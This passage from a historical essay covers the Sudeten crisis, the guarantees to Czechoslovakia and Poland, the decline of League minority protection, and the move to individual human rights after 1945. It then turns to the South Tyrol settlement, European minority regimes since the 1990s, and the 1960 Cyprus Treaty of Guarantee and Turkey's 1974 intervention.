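Henlein published eight demands at Carlsbad on 24 April 1938, including self-government for the German districts, German officials in those districts, and freedom to profess Nazi beliefs. The Prague correspondent of The Times, quoted in the Auckland Star's *Offer of Parley* (1938), thought most of the programme was negotiable. The main obstacles were the party's open National Socialism and its attempt to separate Czechoslovakia from its allies. Britain and France urged Prague to concede as much as it could. The Spectator (1938) warned on 13 May that the Sudeten Germans would use autonomy as the basis for a claim to secede.

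France had a treaty of alliance with Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union had promised to help if France did so first. Britain had no such commitment. Lord Halifax, its foreign secretary, told the dominions' representatives that if France went to war, the outcome would be doubtful and Germany could still overrun Czechoslovakia in the meantime. *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives* records that he hoped for a system of cantons on Swiss lines. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, later told the Commons that Britain could have threatened war, stood aside or mediated. It chose mediation and sent Lord Runciman, a former cabinet minister, to Prague in August. The League, which still guaranteed the Czechoslovak minority treaty, took no part.

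In early September the Czechoslovak government offered the Sudeten region territorial autonomy and full equality for the German language. The newspaper report *Czech Olive Branch* shows that Henlein insisted on the complete Carlsbad programme, though Runciman thought the offer already met almost all of it. Henlein's party then broke off talks over a scuffle between police and one of its deputies. On 12 September Hitler attacked the Czechoslovak government in a speech at Nuremberg. Riots followed in the Sudetenland, and Henlein fled to Germany and called for annexation.

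In a letter to Chamberlain dated 21 September, Runciman blamed Henlein's party for the final break but sympathised with its voters. He wrote, as quoted in *Near Revolt* (Papers Past), that Czech rule had not been "actively oppressive" but had shown "tactlessness, lack of understanding, petty intolerance and discrimination". He recommended transferring the mainly German frontier districts to Germany. His evidence calls for some caution, because Chamberlain had already decided on a transfer when he received the letter.

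Hitler raised his demands once they were met, much as Henlein had done with Prague. When Chamberlain brought him British, French and Czechoslovak agreement to the cession of the Sudetenland on 22 September 1938, Hitler demanded immediate occupation by German troops. At Munich on 29 and 30 September, Germany, Italy, Britain and France agreed on an occupation in stages, without letting Czechoslovakia take part. Its foreign minister accepted the agreement but protested that it had been made "without Czechoslovakia and against her", according to the text published by the Avalon Project, Yale's collection of diplomatic documents.

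Poland then sent Czechoslovakia its own ultimatum and took the district of Teschen, where many Poles lived. Beck's government was using a minority claim to acquire territory four years after he had denounced other states for exploiting such claims.

### The guarantee to what remained of Czechoslovakia

When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, it lost most of its border fortifications and much of its ability to defend itself. In return, Britain and France had offered to guarantee its new frontiers against unprovoked aggression. Germany and Italy promised to add their own guarantees once Czechoslovakia had settled the Polish and Hungarian claims. The territory changed hands within days, but the four powers put off agreeing on the terms of the guarantee.

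On 4 October Sir Thomas Inskip, a British minister, told the Commons that the guarantee was not technically in force, but that Britain felt a "moral obligation" to treat it as if it were. In November British ministers suggested to the French that the guarantee should operate only if three of the four Munich powers agreed. Germany and Italy could then have blocked it together. Luxembourg's collective guarantee had the same defect. By March 1939 the powers had still not reached any agreement.

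On 14 March the Slovak parliament declared independence. That night in Berlin, Hitler told the Czech president, Emil Hácha, that German troops were about to march in, and Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed away his country's independence, and the occupation began at six in the morning.

On the afternoon of 15 March 1939, Chamberlain told the Commons that Slovak independence had "put an end by internal disruption to the State" whose frontiers Britain had meant to guarantee, and that Britain was therefore no longer bound (Hansard). The historian Robert Self notes in *Coming War, March–September 1939* that Chamberlain had told his cabinet that the guarantee did not cover "the exercise of moral pressure". Neither argument is convincing. Chamberlain had just informed the House that the Slovak leader, Jozef Tiso, had met Hitler in Berlin the day before Slovakia declared independence.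 If an aggressor can end a guarantee by first breaking up the country it covers, the guarantee protects very little. Seymour Cocks, a Labour member who had put down a question about the promise for that day, said it would be "kinder and more dignified not to ask" (Hansard).

### Danzig and the guarantee to Poland

Chamberlain saw the occupation of Prague as an important change, because Hitler had previously claimed only to be uniting Germans and was now taking territory from people who were not German. Germany had already asked Poland in October 1938 for the return of Danzig and for a German road and railway across the Polish territory that separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany. Danzig was a plausible grievance, since nearly all its people were German and local Nazis had governed it since 1933. Beck refused the demands in March 1939.

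On 31 March Chamberlain announced that if any action clearly threatened Polish independence and Poland considered it vital to resist, the British government would lend Poland "all support in their power", as quoted in the UK government's *What's the context? 31 March 1939* (2019). France endorsed the pledge. Unlike the promise at Munich, the pledge applied immediately and did not depend on agreement among several powers. It also let Poland judge when the danger was serious enough to fight.

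In the summer of 1939 the German press reported atrocities against Germans in Poland. Some complaints had a basis, because the Polish authorities were closing German schools and clubs and arresting activists. But Hitler had told his generals on 23 May that the real issue was Germany's need for living space in the east, not Danzig. In late August his government drew up sixteen proposals, one of which would have sent both sides' minority complaints to an international commission. Ribbentrop read them to the British ambassador at midnight on 30 August but refused to give him a copy. The next evening SS men posing as Poles attacked the German radio station at Gleiwitz.

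Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later. French troops made a short advance into the Saar, and British aircraft dropped leaflets on Germany. The Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland on 17 September under a secret agreement with Germany, and Polish resistance ended early in October. Allied planners had concluded in the spring that they could do little to relieve Poland at the start of a war, so its fate would depend on the outcome of the whole war.

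The guarantee also failed to deter Germany. One difficulty was that Britain had let its promise to Czechoslovakia lapse only sixteen days before making a larger one to Poland. Even Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, could not believe that Chamberlain would make a firm commitment in eastern Europe. Hitler told his commanders on 22 August that he had seen his opponents at Munich and thought little of them. Germany's pact with the Soviet Union, signed the following night, ruled out help from the only power that could have given Poland substantial support on land.

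### Why the system collapsed

Resentment of unequal duties gave Beck his best argument, and equal duties might have lasted better, since Germany partly observed them in Upper Silesia until 1937. But Poland had lived with the inequality for fourteen years, and it stopped cooperating when the Soviet Union's coming entry into the League and its own pact with Germany had changed what it stood to gain. A universal convention would have put Germany's treatment of all its Jews under League supervision, but Hitler would hardly have stayed in the League to accept that.

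The Council also could not force governments to comply. It relied on persuasion, and Szalayné Sándor finds that the only penalty it could threaten was expulsion from the League, which would hardly deter a government that wanted to leave anyway. This explains why Poland suffered so little for its defiance, although the Council had been just as weak in the 1920s, when governments still negotiated with its committees.

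The role of kin states is harder to judge. Scheu (2018), in *Role mateřských států v systému meziválečné ochrany národnostních menšin*, counts only three formal complaints by a state under the minority treaties, all brought by Germany between 1929 and 1932. He cites the lawyer Peter Hilpold's view that the complaints succeeded on the substance but were politically counterproductive. Kin states mostly worked less openly. In 1924 Hungary's representative in Geneva warned his government that petitioners must not reveal that it was passing them confidential information. Such methods made it easy to dismiss a petition as foreign propaganda. Yet disinterested governments almost never made accusations, so without the kin states many minorities would have had no advocate.

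The loss of great-power support best explains when the system collapsed. The Council's advice had carried weight while Britain, France and Italy broadly agreed and the states they advised needed their goodwill. After 1933 Germany was openly hostile and Italy was moving closer to Germany. Britain and France wanted Poland and Romania as partners, so they could no longer press those governments hard without risking the partnership. Britain and France did press Czechoslovakia in 1938, but on behalf of a minority party that took its orders from Berlin.

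### The verdict of 1947

In November 1947, the United Nations Secretariat reviewed the League's minority protection system for a new subcommission on minorities. It denied that there had been general persecution and held that states had, on the whole, respected minority rights, despite "abuses and injustices here and there". It also thought most minorities had been fairly loyal until Nazi and Fascist propaganda offered them the prospect of new borders. The Secretariat called the question of whether the system had served peace "a matter of some embarrassment", but answered that it might have done so in better circumstances, because minority politicians had joined several governments before Hitler came to power.

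That description is fair to Czechoslovakia, even allowing for Runciman's criticisms, but much too generous to Poland. Besides the raids of 1930 in Galicia, the Polish authorities turned most of the region's Ukrainian schools into bilingual ones, and in 1938 they demolished more than a hundred Orthodox churches around Chełm. Yugoslavia denied that its Macedonians were a minority. Romania had signed its minority treaty to stop Jews being denied citizenship. In January 1938 a Romanian government ordered Jews to prove their citizenship again, and about 225,000 of them, roughly a third of the country's Jews, lost it.

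The study dismissed German complaints largely by pointing to Germany's motives. It was right about the motives, but a government can exploit a true grievance, such as that of the German settlers who won against Poland at the Permanent Court.

### Whether the treaties helped Hitler

Ion Brătianu had warned in 1919 that minorities under foreign protection would look abroad rather than to their own state. The states bound by the treaties later complained that separate schools and institutions had held back national unity, and that hearings in Geneva had given their enemies material for propaganda. On this view, the treaties kept the German minorities organised and aggrieved until Hitler could use them.

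Hitler's conduct does not fit this account well. Germany left the League, and in March 1938 its legation told Henlein's party to stop stressing laws that protected nationalities. Hitler claimed the Sudetenland on the grounds that Germans had a right to belong to Germany, which no minority treaty recognised. Austria, which he annexed first, was a German-speaking state rather than a minority in another state. South Tyrol is the clearest comparison. Its Germans had no minority treaty and had suffered harsher treatment than those of Czechoslovakia, but Hitler wanted Mussolini as an ally. He left the province to Italy, and in 1939 the two governments agreed to move its Germans to the Reich.

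Minority rights were mainly a pretext for Hitler, although an effective one because some of the Sudeten Germans' grievances were real. Better treatment of them would probably not have stopped him from wanting the Sudetenland, but it would have made it harder for Chamberlain and Runciman to present the transfer as just.

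## From minority treaties to individual human rights after 1945

In September 1933, as the League Assembly prepared to debate Germany's treatment of its Jews, Haiti proposed a treaty that would protect everyone. Its delegate, Antoine Frangulis, was a Greek jurist who ran the International Diplomatic Academy in Paris. He wanted all countries, including Germany, to promise equality before the law and protection of life and freedom, whatever a person's race, language or religion. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *All Nations Called on to Guarantee Human Political Rights in Resolution*, he also proposed an international body to deal with minorities who had to emigrate.

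The idea came from André Mandelstam, a former Russian diplomat living in Paris. Dalle Mulle and Bieling show in *The Ambivalent Legacy of Minority Protection for Human Rights* that he based it on Articles 2 and 7 of the Polish treaty of 1919, which covered life and liberty, and equality before the law. Mandelstam had first wanted to extend the minority treaties to every state. After Britain and France resisted this in 1925, he turned to rights that belonged to everyone, which he hoped would not tempt politicians to create minority questions where none existed.

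The Assembly did not take up the convention in 1933, and Haiti failed again when it returned to the idea in 1934. That year its delegate also spoke against Poland's plan to extend minority duties to all League members, as the JTA reported. Haiti's convention would have met the bound states' complaint about unequal duties. It would also have met a complaint from majorities. Juliusz Makarewicz, the main author of Poland's criminal code, detested the 1919 treaty because minorities could complain to the League and Poles could not. But a convention based on Articles 2 and 7 would have left out the school rights that Germany and Poland had fought over for years.

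### Why the victors did not revive the League system

By 1945 many Allied governments regarded minorities as a fifth column, a group inside a country that works for its enemy, and Henlein's party had given them some reason to. The historian Richard Evans recounts that Edvard Beneš, who led the Czechoslovak government in exile, pushed aside Wenzel Jaksch's Sudeten German Social Democrats, who wanted a multinational state after the war.

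At Potsdam on 2 August 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed that the Germans remaining in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary would have to move to Germany "in an orderly and humane manner". Soldiers and militias had already begun driving people out, often brutally. About twelve million Germans left eastern Europe between 1944 and 1950, most of them fleeing or forced out, and hundreds of thousands died. The Germans had murdered most of Poland's Jews, and the Soviet Union had annexed the districts where most of Poland's Ukrainians lived. Poland therefore had far fewer minorities to protect, but other countries still had large ones, such as Romania's Hungarians.

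The great powers also did not want to be supervised themselves. Glendon (2020) notes that Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin settled the matters most important to them before they invited the other Allies to discuss the United Nations. The Charter of 1945 committed the new organisation to promote human rights but barred it from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Britain and France did not want outside supervision of their colonies. An internal American document of January 1947, cited by Dalle Mulle and Bieling, acknowledged that discrimination against Black Americans and the treatment of Native Americans could invite international intervention.

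In the same year the UN Commission on Human Rights decided that it had no power to act on complaints, so petitioners could expect less from it than they could even from the League. The UN Secretariat also published a fairly favorable assessment of the League system in 1947, but it did not persuade governments to restore that system.

### The article missing from the Universal Declaration

The first draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protected minorities. John Humphrey, the Canadian head of the UN's human rights staff, proposed giving them the right to run their own schools and to use their own language in court. In June 1948 the Commission on Human Rights voted 10 to 6 to leave out any such article. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the commission, said that minority questions did not exist on the American continent. The French delegate said that France had become a homogeneous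 state by rigorously applying universal human rights. Ukraine's delegate countered that a right to education did not entitle a child to be taught in his own language.

That October, a committee of the General Assembly made a similar decision about the Genocide Convention. It voted 25 to 16 to remove the draft's provision on "cultural genocide", meaning acts intended to destroy a group's language, religion or culture, such as banning its language from schools. Several delegates said the subject belonged in the Universal Declaration, although the commission had removed it from that document four months earlier.

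The Soviet Union was the minority article's strongest supporter, but it had deported entire peoples to Central Asia and Siberia during the war, so its motives were easy to doubt. Denmark also submitted a text. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which had all been bound by the old treaties, supported a minority article too, though by 1948 all three had communist governments. On 10 December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration without one. In *Fate of minorities* (1948), a resolution adopted the same day, the Assembly said that it could not "remain indifferent" to minorities but that a uniform solution was difficult, and it sent the subject back for study.

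### Whether the old treaties were still in force

Nobody had formally repealed the minority treaties, and the United Nations study of 1950 concluded that neither the war nor the end of the League's guarantee had by itself extinguished them. But it found that, generally speaking, the system should be considered "as having ceased to exist", under the doctrine that a treaty can lapse when circumstances change radically. The League had gone, borders and populations had moved, and the Charter had introduced human rights for all. The study made exceptions for Finland's agreement with Sweden on Åland and for the Lausanne clauses on Greece and Turkey.

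The study's reasoning about the Germans whom Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary had allowed to stay is troubling. It argued that a state entitled to expel a minority could also keep it without special protection, because "the greater power includes the lesser". In the study's view, a state invoking changed circumstances needed the other parties' consent or a ruling from an international body. No court ever gave a general ruling, and Khan (2016) notes that some authors dispute when and how the obligations lapsed.

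The peace treaties of 1947 offered a weak replacement. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania promised to respect human rights, and disputes were to go to commissions with one member from each side and a third chosen jointly. Western governments accused all three of breaches after political trials, including that of Hungary's Cardinal Mindszenty in 1949. The three governments refused to appoint their members. The UN Secretary-General could pick the third member if the parties failed to agree, but the International Court of Justice held in *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950) that he could not do so until both sides had appointed their own members. An accused government could therefore block a case by refusing to appoint a member, which Poland could not have done under Article 12 of its minority treaty.

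Minority rights reappeared in a general treaty in 1966, in Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the article, persons belonging to ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities "shall not be denied the right", together with others of their group, to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language. The article does not mention public money or schools, and it applies only in states where minorities "exist". France declared that the article did not apply to it.

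A separate protocol lets individuals complain to a committee of experts, whose findings are not binding. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman in Canada, had lost her legal status as an Indian when she married a non-Indian man, and with it her right to live on her reserve. In 1981 the committee found that Canada had breached Article 27, and Canada changed the law in 1985.

### What the European Convention changed

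Western European governments went further with the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950 and in force from 1953, which placed the same duties on every state that ratified it. At first, a person could complain against his own state only if it had agreed to such complaints, and only to a commission that filtered cases for the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Britain agreed in 1966 and France in 1981. Since November 1998 individuals have been able to apply directly to the Court, and no state bound by the Convention can opt out of such applications. Unlike a petitioner to the League, an applicant to the Court is a party to the case, can answer the government's arguments and may win a binding judgment.

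The Convention has no article on minorities. It forbids discrimination on grounds that include "association with a national minority", but only in the enjoyment of the rights it lists, and these do not include schooling in a minority's language. In the Belgian Linguistic case of 1968, French-speaking parents in Flanders wanted state-supported schools in French, but the Court held that Belgium did not have to provide them. It found one breach, in rules that kept some children out of French-language schools in six communes near Brussels because of where their parents lived. Article 9 of the Polish treaty would have given parents in such districts a much better claim.

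The European Court of Human Rights later used some of the same reasoning as the Albanian schools opinion of 1935. In 2000 it held that a state can discriminate by treating people alike when their situations are significantly different. In 2007 it ruled against the Czech Republic for placing disproportionate numbers of Roma children in schools for pupils with learning difficulties, although the rules did not mention Roma.

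These judgments protect members of minorities, but they do not give a community its own school committee or a share of the budget. The Strasbourg court has also been less willing to let people define themselves than the Permanent Court was in its 1928 ruling on German schools. In 2004 it let Poland refuse to register an association that called Silesians a national minority, because recognition might have brought electoral privileges.

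The minority treaties had also named a guarantor for particular groups. Under the European Convention, a committee of all member governments supervises the execution of judgments, and no government has special responsibility for any minority. This spreads the duty fairly, but a government that delays compliance, as Greece has over the Turkish Union of Xanthi, faces little beyond repeated criticism.

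### Mazower's argument and the replies

The historian Mark Mazower argues that the move to individual rights was partly a retreat. In an interview for The Open University's *The problem with Individual rights*, he says that the great powers had given up on minorities, so they "quite self-consciously" dismantled the League's legal protection and replaced it with a largely verbal commitment to human rights. He gives the example of an Amnesty International report on Bosnia in 1992, which described abuses against individuals when the important fact was that an organised campaign was driving out a whole community. Times Higher Education's *Mixed inheritance*, drawing on his work, adds that the Universal Declaration left enforcement to "national tribunals", which in many countries meant the courts of the state that had committed the abuse.

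Dalle Mulle and Bieling accept much of this but think Mazower draws too sharp a line between the two systems. The minority treaties already contained the individual rights that Mandelstam borrowed. The 1948 dispute was also about more than individuals and groups, because Western and Latin American delegates openly defended a state's right to assimilate its minorities. The outcome therefore favoured one kind of group, the national majority. This strengthens the charge that minorities lost protection but changes the explanation for that loss.

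A La Vie des idées review (2010) of Mazower's book on the UN's origins questions his evidence, objecting that some of the thinkers he chose to study had only a marginal influence on the organisation.

The thesis is weakest where it implies that minority rights were enforceable before 1945. The League had stopped protecting most minorities well before anyone drafted the Universal Declaration, and the Ukrainians of Galicia had received little help even in 1932. After 1945 minorities lost their legal rights to schools, to the use of their language and to sue before an international court, but they lost much less in practice because so little of the system still worked. The European Court eventually provided better enforcement than the League had, but for a narrower set of rights and after a gap of decades.

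### South Tyrol

South Tyrol, a German-speaking province that the Allies let Italy keep after the war, had a specific international promise throughout this period. On 5 September 1946 the Austrian foreign minister, Karl Gruber, and the Italian prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, signed an agreement in Paris that became an annex to Italy's peace treaty. It promised German speakers schools in their own language, the use of German alongside Italian in public offices, a fairer share of public jobs, and autonomous legislative and executive power.

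The agreement did not clearly define which territory would be autonomous. In 1948 Italy gave most of the powers to a larger region that also included Trentino, where Italian speakers formed a large majority. Italian speakers in the larger region could then outvote the German speakers whom autonomy was meant to protect. In 1957 tens of thousands gathered at Sigmundskron castle to demand autonomy for South Tyrol alone.

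Austria recovered full sovereignty in 1955 and joined the UN that December. In 1960 its foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, took the dispute to the General Assembly. Italy argued that it was a legal question for the International Court of Justice, while Austria wanted a political settlement. The Assembly's resolution of 31 October 1960 urged the two states to negotiate and, if that failed, to consider other peaceful means, including the Court. Austria also sued Italy under the European Convention over the trial of six young South Tyroleans for killing an Italian customs officer, but the Convention's commission found no breach.

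Separatists were by then bombing electricity pylons and other targets, and the violence eventually killed about twenty people. Italy appointed a commission of nineteen members, eight of them from the German- and Ladin-speaking minorities, to look for a solution. The "package" of 1969 contained 137 measures and a timetable for carrying them out. The South Tyrolean People's Party approved it with only about 53 percent of the delegates' votes.

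A new autonomy statute in 1972 moved most of the powers to the province. Public jobs are shared according to the size of each language group, and a joint commission of state and provincial representatives prepares the decrees that implement the statute. Austria declared the dispute closed only in June 1992, once Italy had carried out the package. The two states also agreed that either could take future disputes about the 1946 agreement to the International Court.

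Unlike the powers that recognised Romania in 1880, Austria had kept something it could withhold until Italy carried out its promises. Austria was also a kin state that no longer sought the territory, much like Sweden over Åland, so Italy could make concessions without expecting a demand for the province. Italy's constitution gave the promises force in domestic law, and the minority had a disciplined party and a local parliament. The UN helped modestly, as its resolution made it harder for Italy to treat the matter as purely domestic.

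German speakers are still about 69 percent of the population, and the province keeps most of the taxes raised there. In recent years it has mainly complained that Italy's Constitutional Court narrowed its powers after a constitutional reform in 2001. In 2025 the province and the Italian government agreed on an amendment to restore many of those powers. The settlement also has drawbacks. Schools remain largely separate by language, and residents must declare a language group to compete for many public jobs. But the dispute, which led to bombings in the 1960s, is now mostly about legislative powers.

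### The return of minority rights in the 1990s

The wars in Yugoslavia and the break-up of the Soviet Union made minorities a security question again. In 1992 the body that became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) created a High Commissioner on National Minorities. The title uses "on" rather than "for" because the commissioner works to prevent conflict and does not take up individual complaints. The commissioner can travel to a country and speak to both sides without waiting for a petition, which the League's committees did not do.

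Max van der Stoel, a former Dutch foreign minister, was the first High Commissioner on National Minorities. In 1993 Estonia's parliament passed a law that left many of the country's Russian-speaking residents unsure whether they could stay. The president delayed signing it and asked for outside opinions, and parliament amended it after van der Stoel and others advised changes. Like the Committees of Three, he worked mostly in private, but he could return to check what happened next.

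The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, in force since 1998, is the first binding multilateral treaty devoted to minorities in general. It covers language, schooling and participation in public life, but many of its duties apply only "as far as possible" or where there is "sufficient demand". Independent experts visit each state and report on it, but no court can enforce the treaty. France and Turkey never signed it, and Greece and Belgium have not ratified it.

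The European Union supplied the pressure these bodies lacked. In 1993 it made "respect for and protection of minorities" a condition of membership for the states of central and eastern Europe. Latvia, for example, had let residents without citizenship apply for it only in stages, according to their age and place of birth. It abolished this timetable in 1998 under pressure from van der Stoel and the EU, and voters upheld the change in a referendum. The old quarrel over unequal duties returned, because France and Greece were already members and did not have to meet the condition. The EU also lost its strongest means of pressure once a candidate had joined.

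Latvia finished switching its state-funded schools to teaching only in Latvian in September 2025. The European Court of Human Rights had already found in 2023 that an earlier reduction in Russian-language teaching did not breach the Convention. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had revived the fear that a kin state would use its minority as a pretext for intervention, and this time the fear was reasonable. But it is still a poor reason to deny children lessons in their own language, because they have no influence over the Russian government.

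Russia left the European Convention in 2022, so members of its minorities can no longer bring cases about new abuses to the court in Strasbourg. It left the Framework Convention in 2024. The OSCE needs consensus among its members, including Russia, and did not agree on a regular annual budget from 2021 to 2025. Within the EU, more than a million people signed the Minority SafePack initiative, which asked for European laws on minority languages and cultures. In 2021 the European Commission declined to propose new laws, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2025.

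The membership condition still influences countries seeking to join the Union. Ukraine revised its minority law in 2023 to meet it, partly for the sake of the Hungarians of Transcarpathia. Hungary, their kin state, nevertheless blocked the next stage of Ukraine's membership talks throughout 2025, citing the minority's treatment among its reasons.

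## Cyprus: three guarantors and the invasion of 1974

While western Europe was adopting human rights treaties that covered everyone, Cyprus received a guarantee of the older kind from Britain, Greece and Turkey, which had interests of their own. Britain had ruled the island since 1878. In the 1960 census, about 77 percent of the population were Greek Cypriots and 18 percent Turkish Cypriots. From 1955 a Greek Cypriot organisation, EOKA, fought the British for *enosis*, or union with Greece. Many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition instead, because they feared becoming a minority in the Greek state. In February 1959 Greece and Turkey agreed at Zurich that Cyprus would be independent, and Britain and the leaders of both communities accepted this in London later that month.

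### The settlement of 1960

The new republic had a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each elected by his own community. Either could veto most decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security, as Mendelson explains in *Opinion of Professor M.H. Mendelson*, a legal opinion on the settlement. Turkish Cypriots also received three of the ten ministries, 30 percent of the seats in parliament and of civil service jobs, and 40 percent of the army. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the deputies of each community. The main arrangements were set out in the constitution's "Basic Articles", which nobody had the power to amend.

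Three treaties accompanied the constitution. One let Britain keep two areas of sovereign territory for military bases. The Treaty of Alliance brought 950 Greek and 650 Turkish soldiers to the island. The third, the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), has five articles:

- In Article I, Cyprus promised to maintain its independence and respect its constitution. It also promised not to join any state in a political or economic union, and it banned activity promoting union or partition.
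- In Article II, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence, territory and security, together with the "state of affairs" set up by the Basic Articles. They too undertook to prohibit, as far as it concerned them, activity aimed at union or partition.
- Article III protected the British bases.
- Article IV dealt with breaches.
- Article V brought the treaty into force at once and provided for its registration with the United Nations.

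Under Article IV, the guarantors had to "consult together with respect to the representations or measures necessary" to make the parties observe the treaty. If joint action proved impossible, each could "take action" alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing" the arrangements the treaty had created.

The guarantee was therefore collective at first, but each guarantor could act alone if joint action failed, so none could block the others by refusing to act, as a signatory could under Lord Derby's reading of the Luxembourg treaty. But Article IV did not oblige anyone to act, and it named no court or neutral body to decide whether a breach had occurred or when a guarantor that had intervened should leave. The treaty protected Cyprus against its neighbours but also bound it in its treatment of its Turkish minority, and Turkey was one of the three guarantors that judged whether Cyprus had complied.

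### The crises of 1963, 1964 and 1967

The constitution worked badly from the start. Turkish Cypriot deputies blocked tax laws, and the two communities could not agree on separate town councils. In November 1963 President Makarios, the Greek Cypriot archbishop, proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed the vetoes and the separate majorities. Turkey rejected them, and fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December. By the following summer more than 500 people had died, about two-thirds of them Turkish Cypriots. Some 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, roughly a quarter of the community, fled to armed enclaves.

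Accounts differ on whether the Turkish Cypriots left the government or were driven out of it. Greek Cypriots then ran the republic alone. The constitution required Turkish Cypriots to take part, but Greek Cypriots argued that their absence made it necessary to govern without them. Mendelson replies, in the copy of his opinion published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that the necessity "seems to have been largely self-induced".

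The guarantors at first formed a joint truce force under British command in the last days of 1963, but Britain supplied nearly all of it and soon wanted someone else to take over. The Security Council sent UN peacekeepers in March 1964. Nicolet, in *British Policy Towards Cyprus, 1960–1974*, argues that Britain's withdrawal from its leading role early that year pushed the Americans to take the lead in Cyprus diplomacy. The peacekeepers reduced the fighting, but nobody restored the constitution that the three powers had guaranteed.

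Turkey prepared to invade in June 1964. President Lyndon Johnson warned its prime minister that NATO might not defend Turkey if a landing led the Soviet Union to intervene, and Turkey called off the operation. In August its aircraft bombed Greek Cypriot forces that were attacking a coastal enclave.

In November 1967 Greek Cypriot forces killed more than twenty Turkish Cypriots in two villages, and Turkey again threatened to invade. An American envoy, Cyrus Vance, negotiated an agreement under which Greece, ruled by the army since that April, withdrew several thousand soldiers it had sent to the island beyond the treaty limit. In this case the threat of invasion improved the minority's position without a war.

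### July and August 1974

On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, under officers from Greece, overthrew Makarios on the orders of the Greek junta and installed Nikos Sampson, a former EOKA gunman whom Turkish Cypriots had particular reason to fear. Makarios escaped with British help.

Greece had attacked a state it guaranteed. Bülent Ecevit, the Turkish prime minister, flew to London on 17 July to propose joint action, but Britain refused to take part or to let Turkey use its bases. James Callaghan, the foreign secretary, later told a parliamentary committee "I dare say legally we had" a right to use force, but he seems to have doubted that using it was wise. Britain had thousands of troops on the island, but intervention could have meant fighting alongside Turkey against Greek-led forces, and the United States opposed military action.

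The committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had the legal right, the moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene, but did not "for reasons which the government refuses to give". When the Commons discussed its report, one Conservative member complained that it ignored the persecution of Turkish Cypriots between 1960 and 1974 (Hansard (1976)).

Turkish troops landed near Kyrenia, on the north coast, on 20 July. By the ceasefire two days later, they held a narrow corridor from there to Nicosia, covering a few percent of the island. On 23 July the junta in Athens collapsed and Sampson resigned. Glafcos Clerides, the speaker of parliament, became acting president as the constitution provided.

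The guarantors and the two communities then negotiated in Geneva. Turkey demanded that about a third of the island come under Turkish Cypriot administration. Clerides asked for a day and a half to consult Nicosia. Turkey refused and launched a second, larger offensive on 14 August.

When the fighting stopped on 16 August, Turkish forces held more than a third of Cyprus (37 percent, according to the Cyprus News Agency). Between 160,000 and 200,000 Greek Cypriots, about a third of their community, had fled south or soon would. Some 40,000 to 60,000 Turkish Cypriots moved north, many under a 1975 agreement. Soldiers and gunmen killed civilians on both sides. About 2,000 people went missing in 1974 and in the earlier violence, roughly three-quarters of them Greek Cypriots.

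### Whether the treaty allowed force

Turkey said it was carrying out its duties as a guarantor. The first dispute was over the word "action". Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, retells the scholar Stephen Xydis's account of the Zurich talks. Turkey wanted the text to mention "military" action, and Greece objected that the UN Charter forbade this without Security Council approval. They settled on "action" alone, which each could read in its own way. Xydis had interviewed the Greek negotiators, so this is one side's version, but it fits the wording.

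Elihu Lauterpacht, a British lawyer whom the Cypriot government consulted in January 1964, advised that the treaty was valid but gave no right of armed intervention. The opposing argument is that the UN Charter uses "action", the treaty's word, for operations by air, sea and land forces. A right to act alone that covered only protest would also have added little, since any state may protest without a treaty. The text can be read to allow force but does not clearly grant a right to use it.

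The UN Charter is a greater obstacle for Turkey. It forbids the use of force against a state's territory or independence, and under Article 103 its obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. Defenders of the intervention answer that Cyprus had consented in advance. The jurist Ian Brownlie accepted that a state could lawfully give such consent, and cited a 1903 treaty in which Cuba let the United States intervene to preserve Cuban independence. Kareklas replies that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no treaty can set it aside. Mendelson points out that lawyers still disputed whether such norms existed when the parties signed the treaty in 1960, and that no party has since used the formal procedure for having it declared invalid.

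International bodies gave Turkey some support at first. On 29 July 1974 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly described the landing as the exercise of a treaty right. On the day of the landing, the Security Council had demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention, but it did not name Turkey.

Kareklas also argues that Turkey never properly consulted Greece, although Article IV required it to. That objection is weaker, because the Greek government had organised the coup and could hardly have been expected to help reverse it.

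The second offensive is much harder to defend. By then the junta had fallen, and a constitutional successor to Makarios was negotiating in Geneva. Turkey could fairly say that the state of affairs created in 1960 had not existed since 1963, and that restoring a purely Greek Cypriot government would not bring it back. Many Turkish Cypriots still lived outside the Turkish lines, some of them in danger. But an army whose "sole aim" was to restore the 1960 settlement could not lawfully divide the island, especially since Turkey had promised in Article II to prohibit activity aimed at partition. In a passage Kareklas quotes, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 1987 that extending the occupation in August 1974 was illegal under both the 1960 treaties and the Charter.

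In November 1974 the UN General Assembly called for the speedy withdrawal of all foreign forces, and Turkey voted in favour. The United Nations University's *Cyprus (1974)* (2024) describes how the Assembly combined such calls with support for negotiations. In 1983 the Turkish Cypriots declared a separate state, the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises. The Security Council called the declaration incompatible with the Treaty of Guarantee.

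### The European Court's judgments

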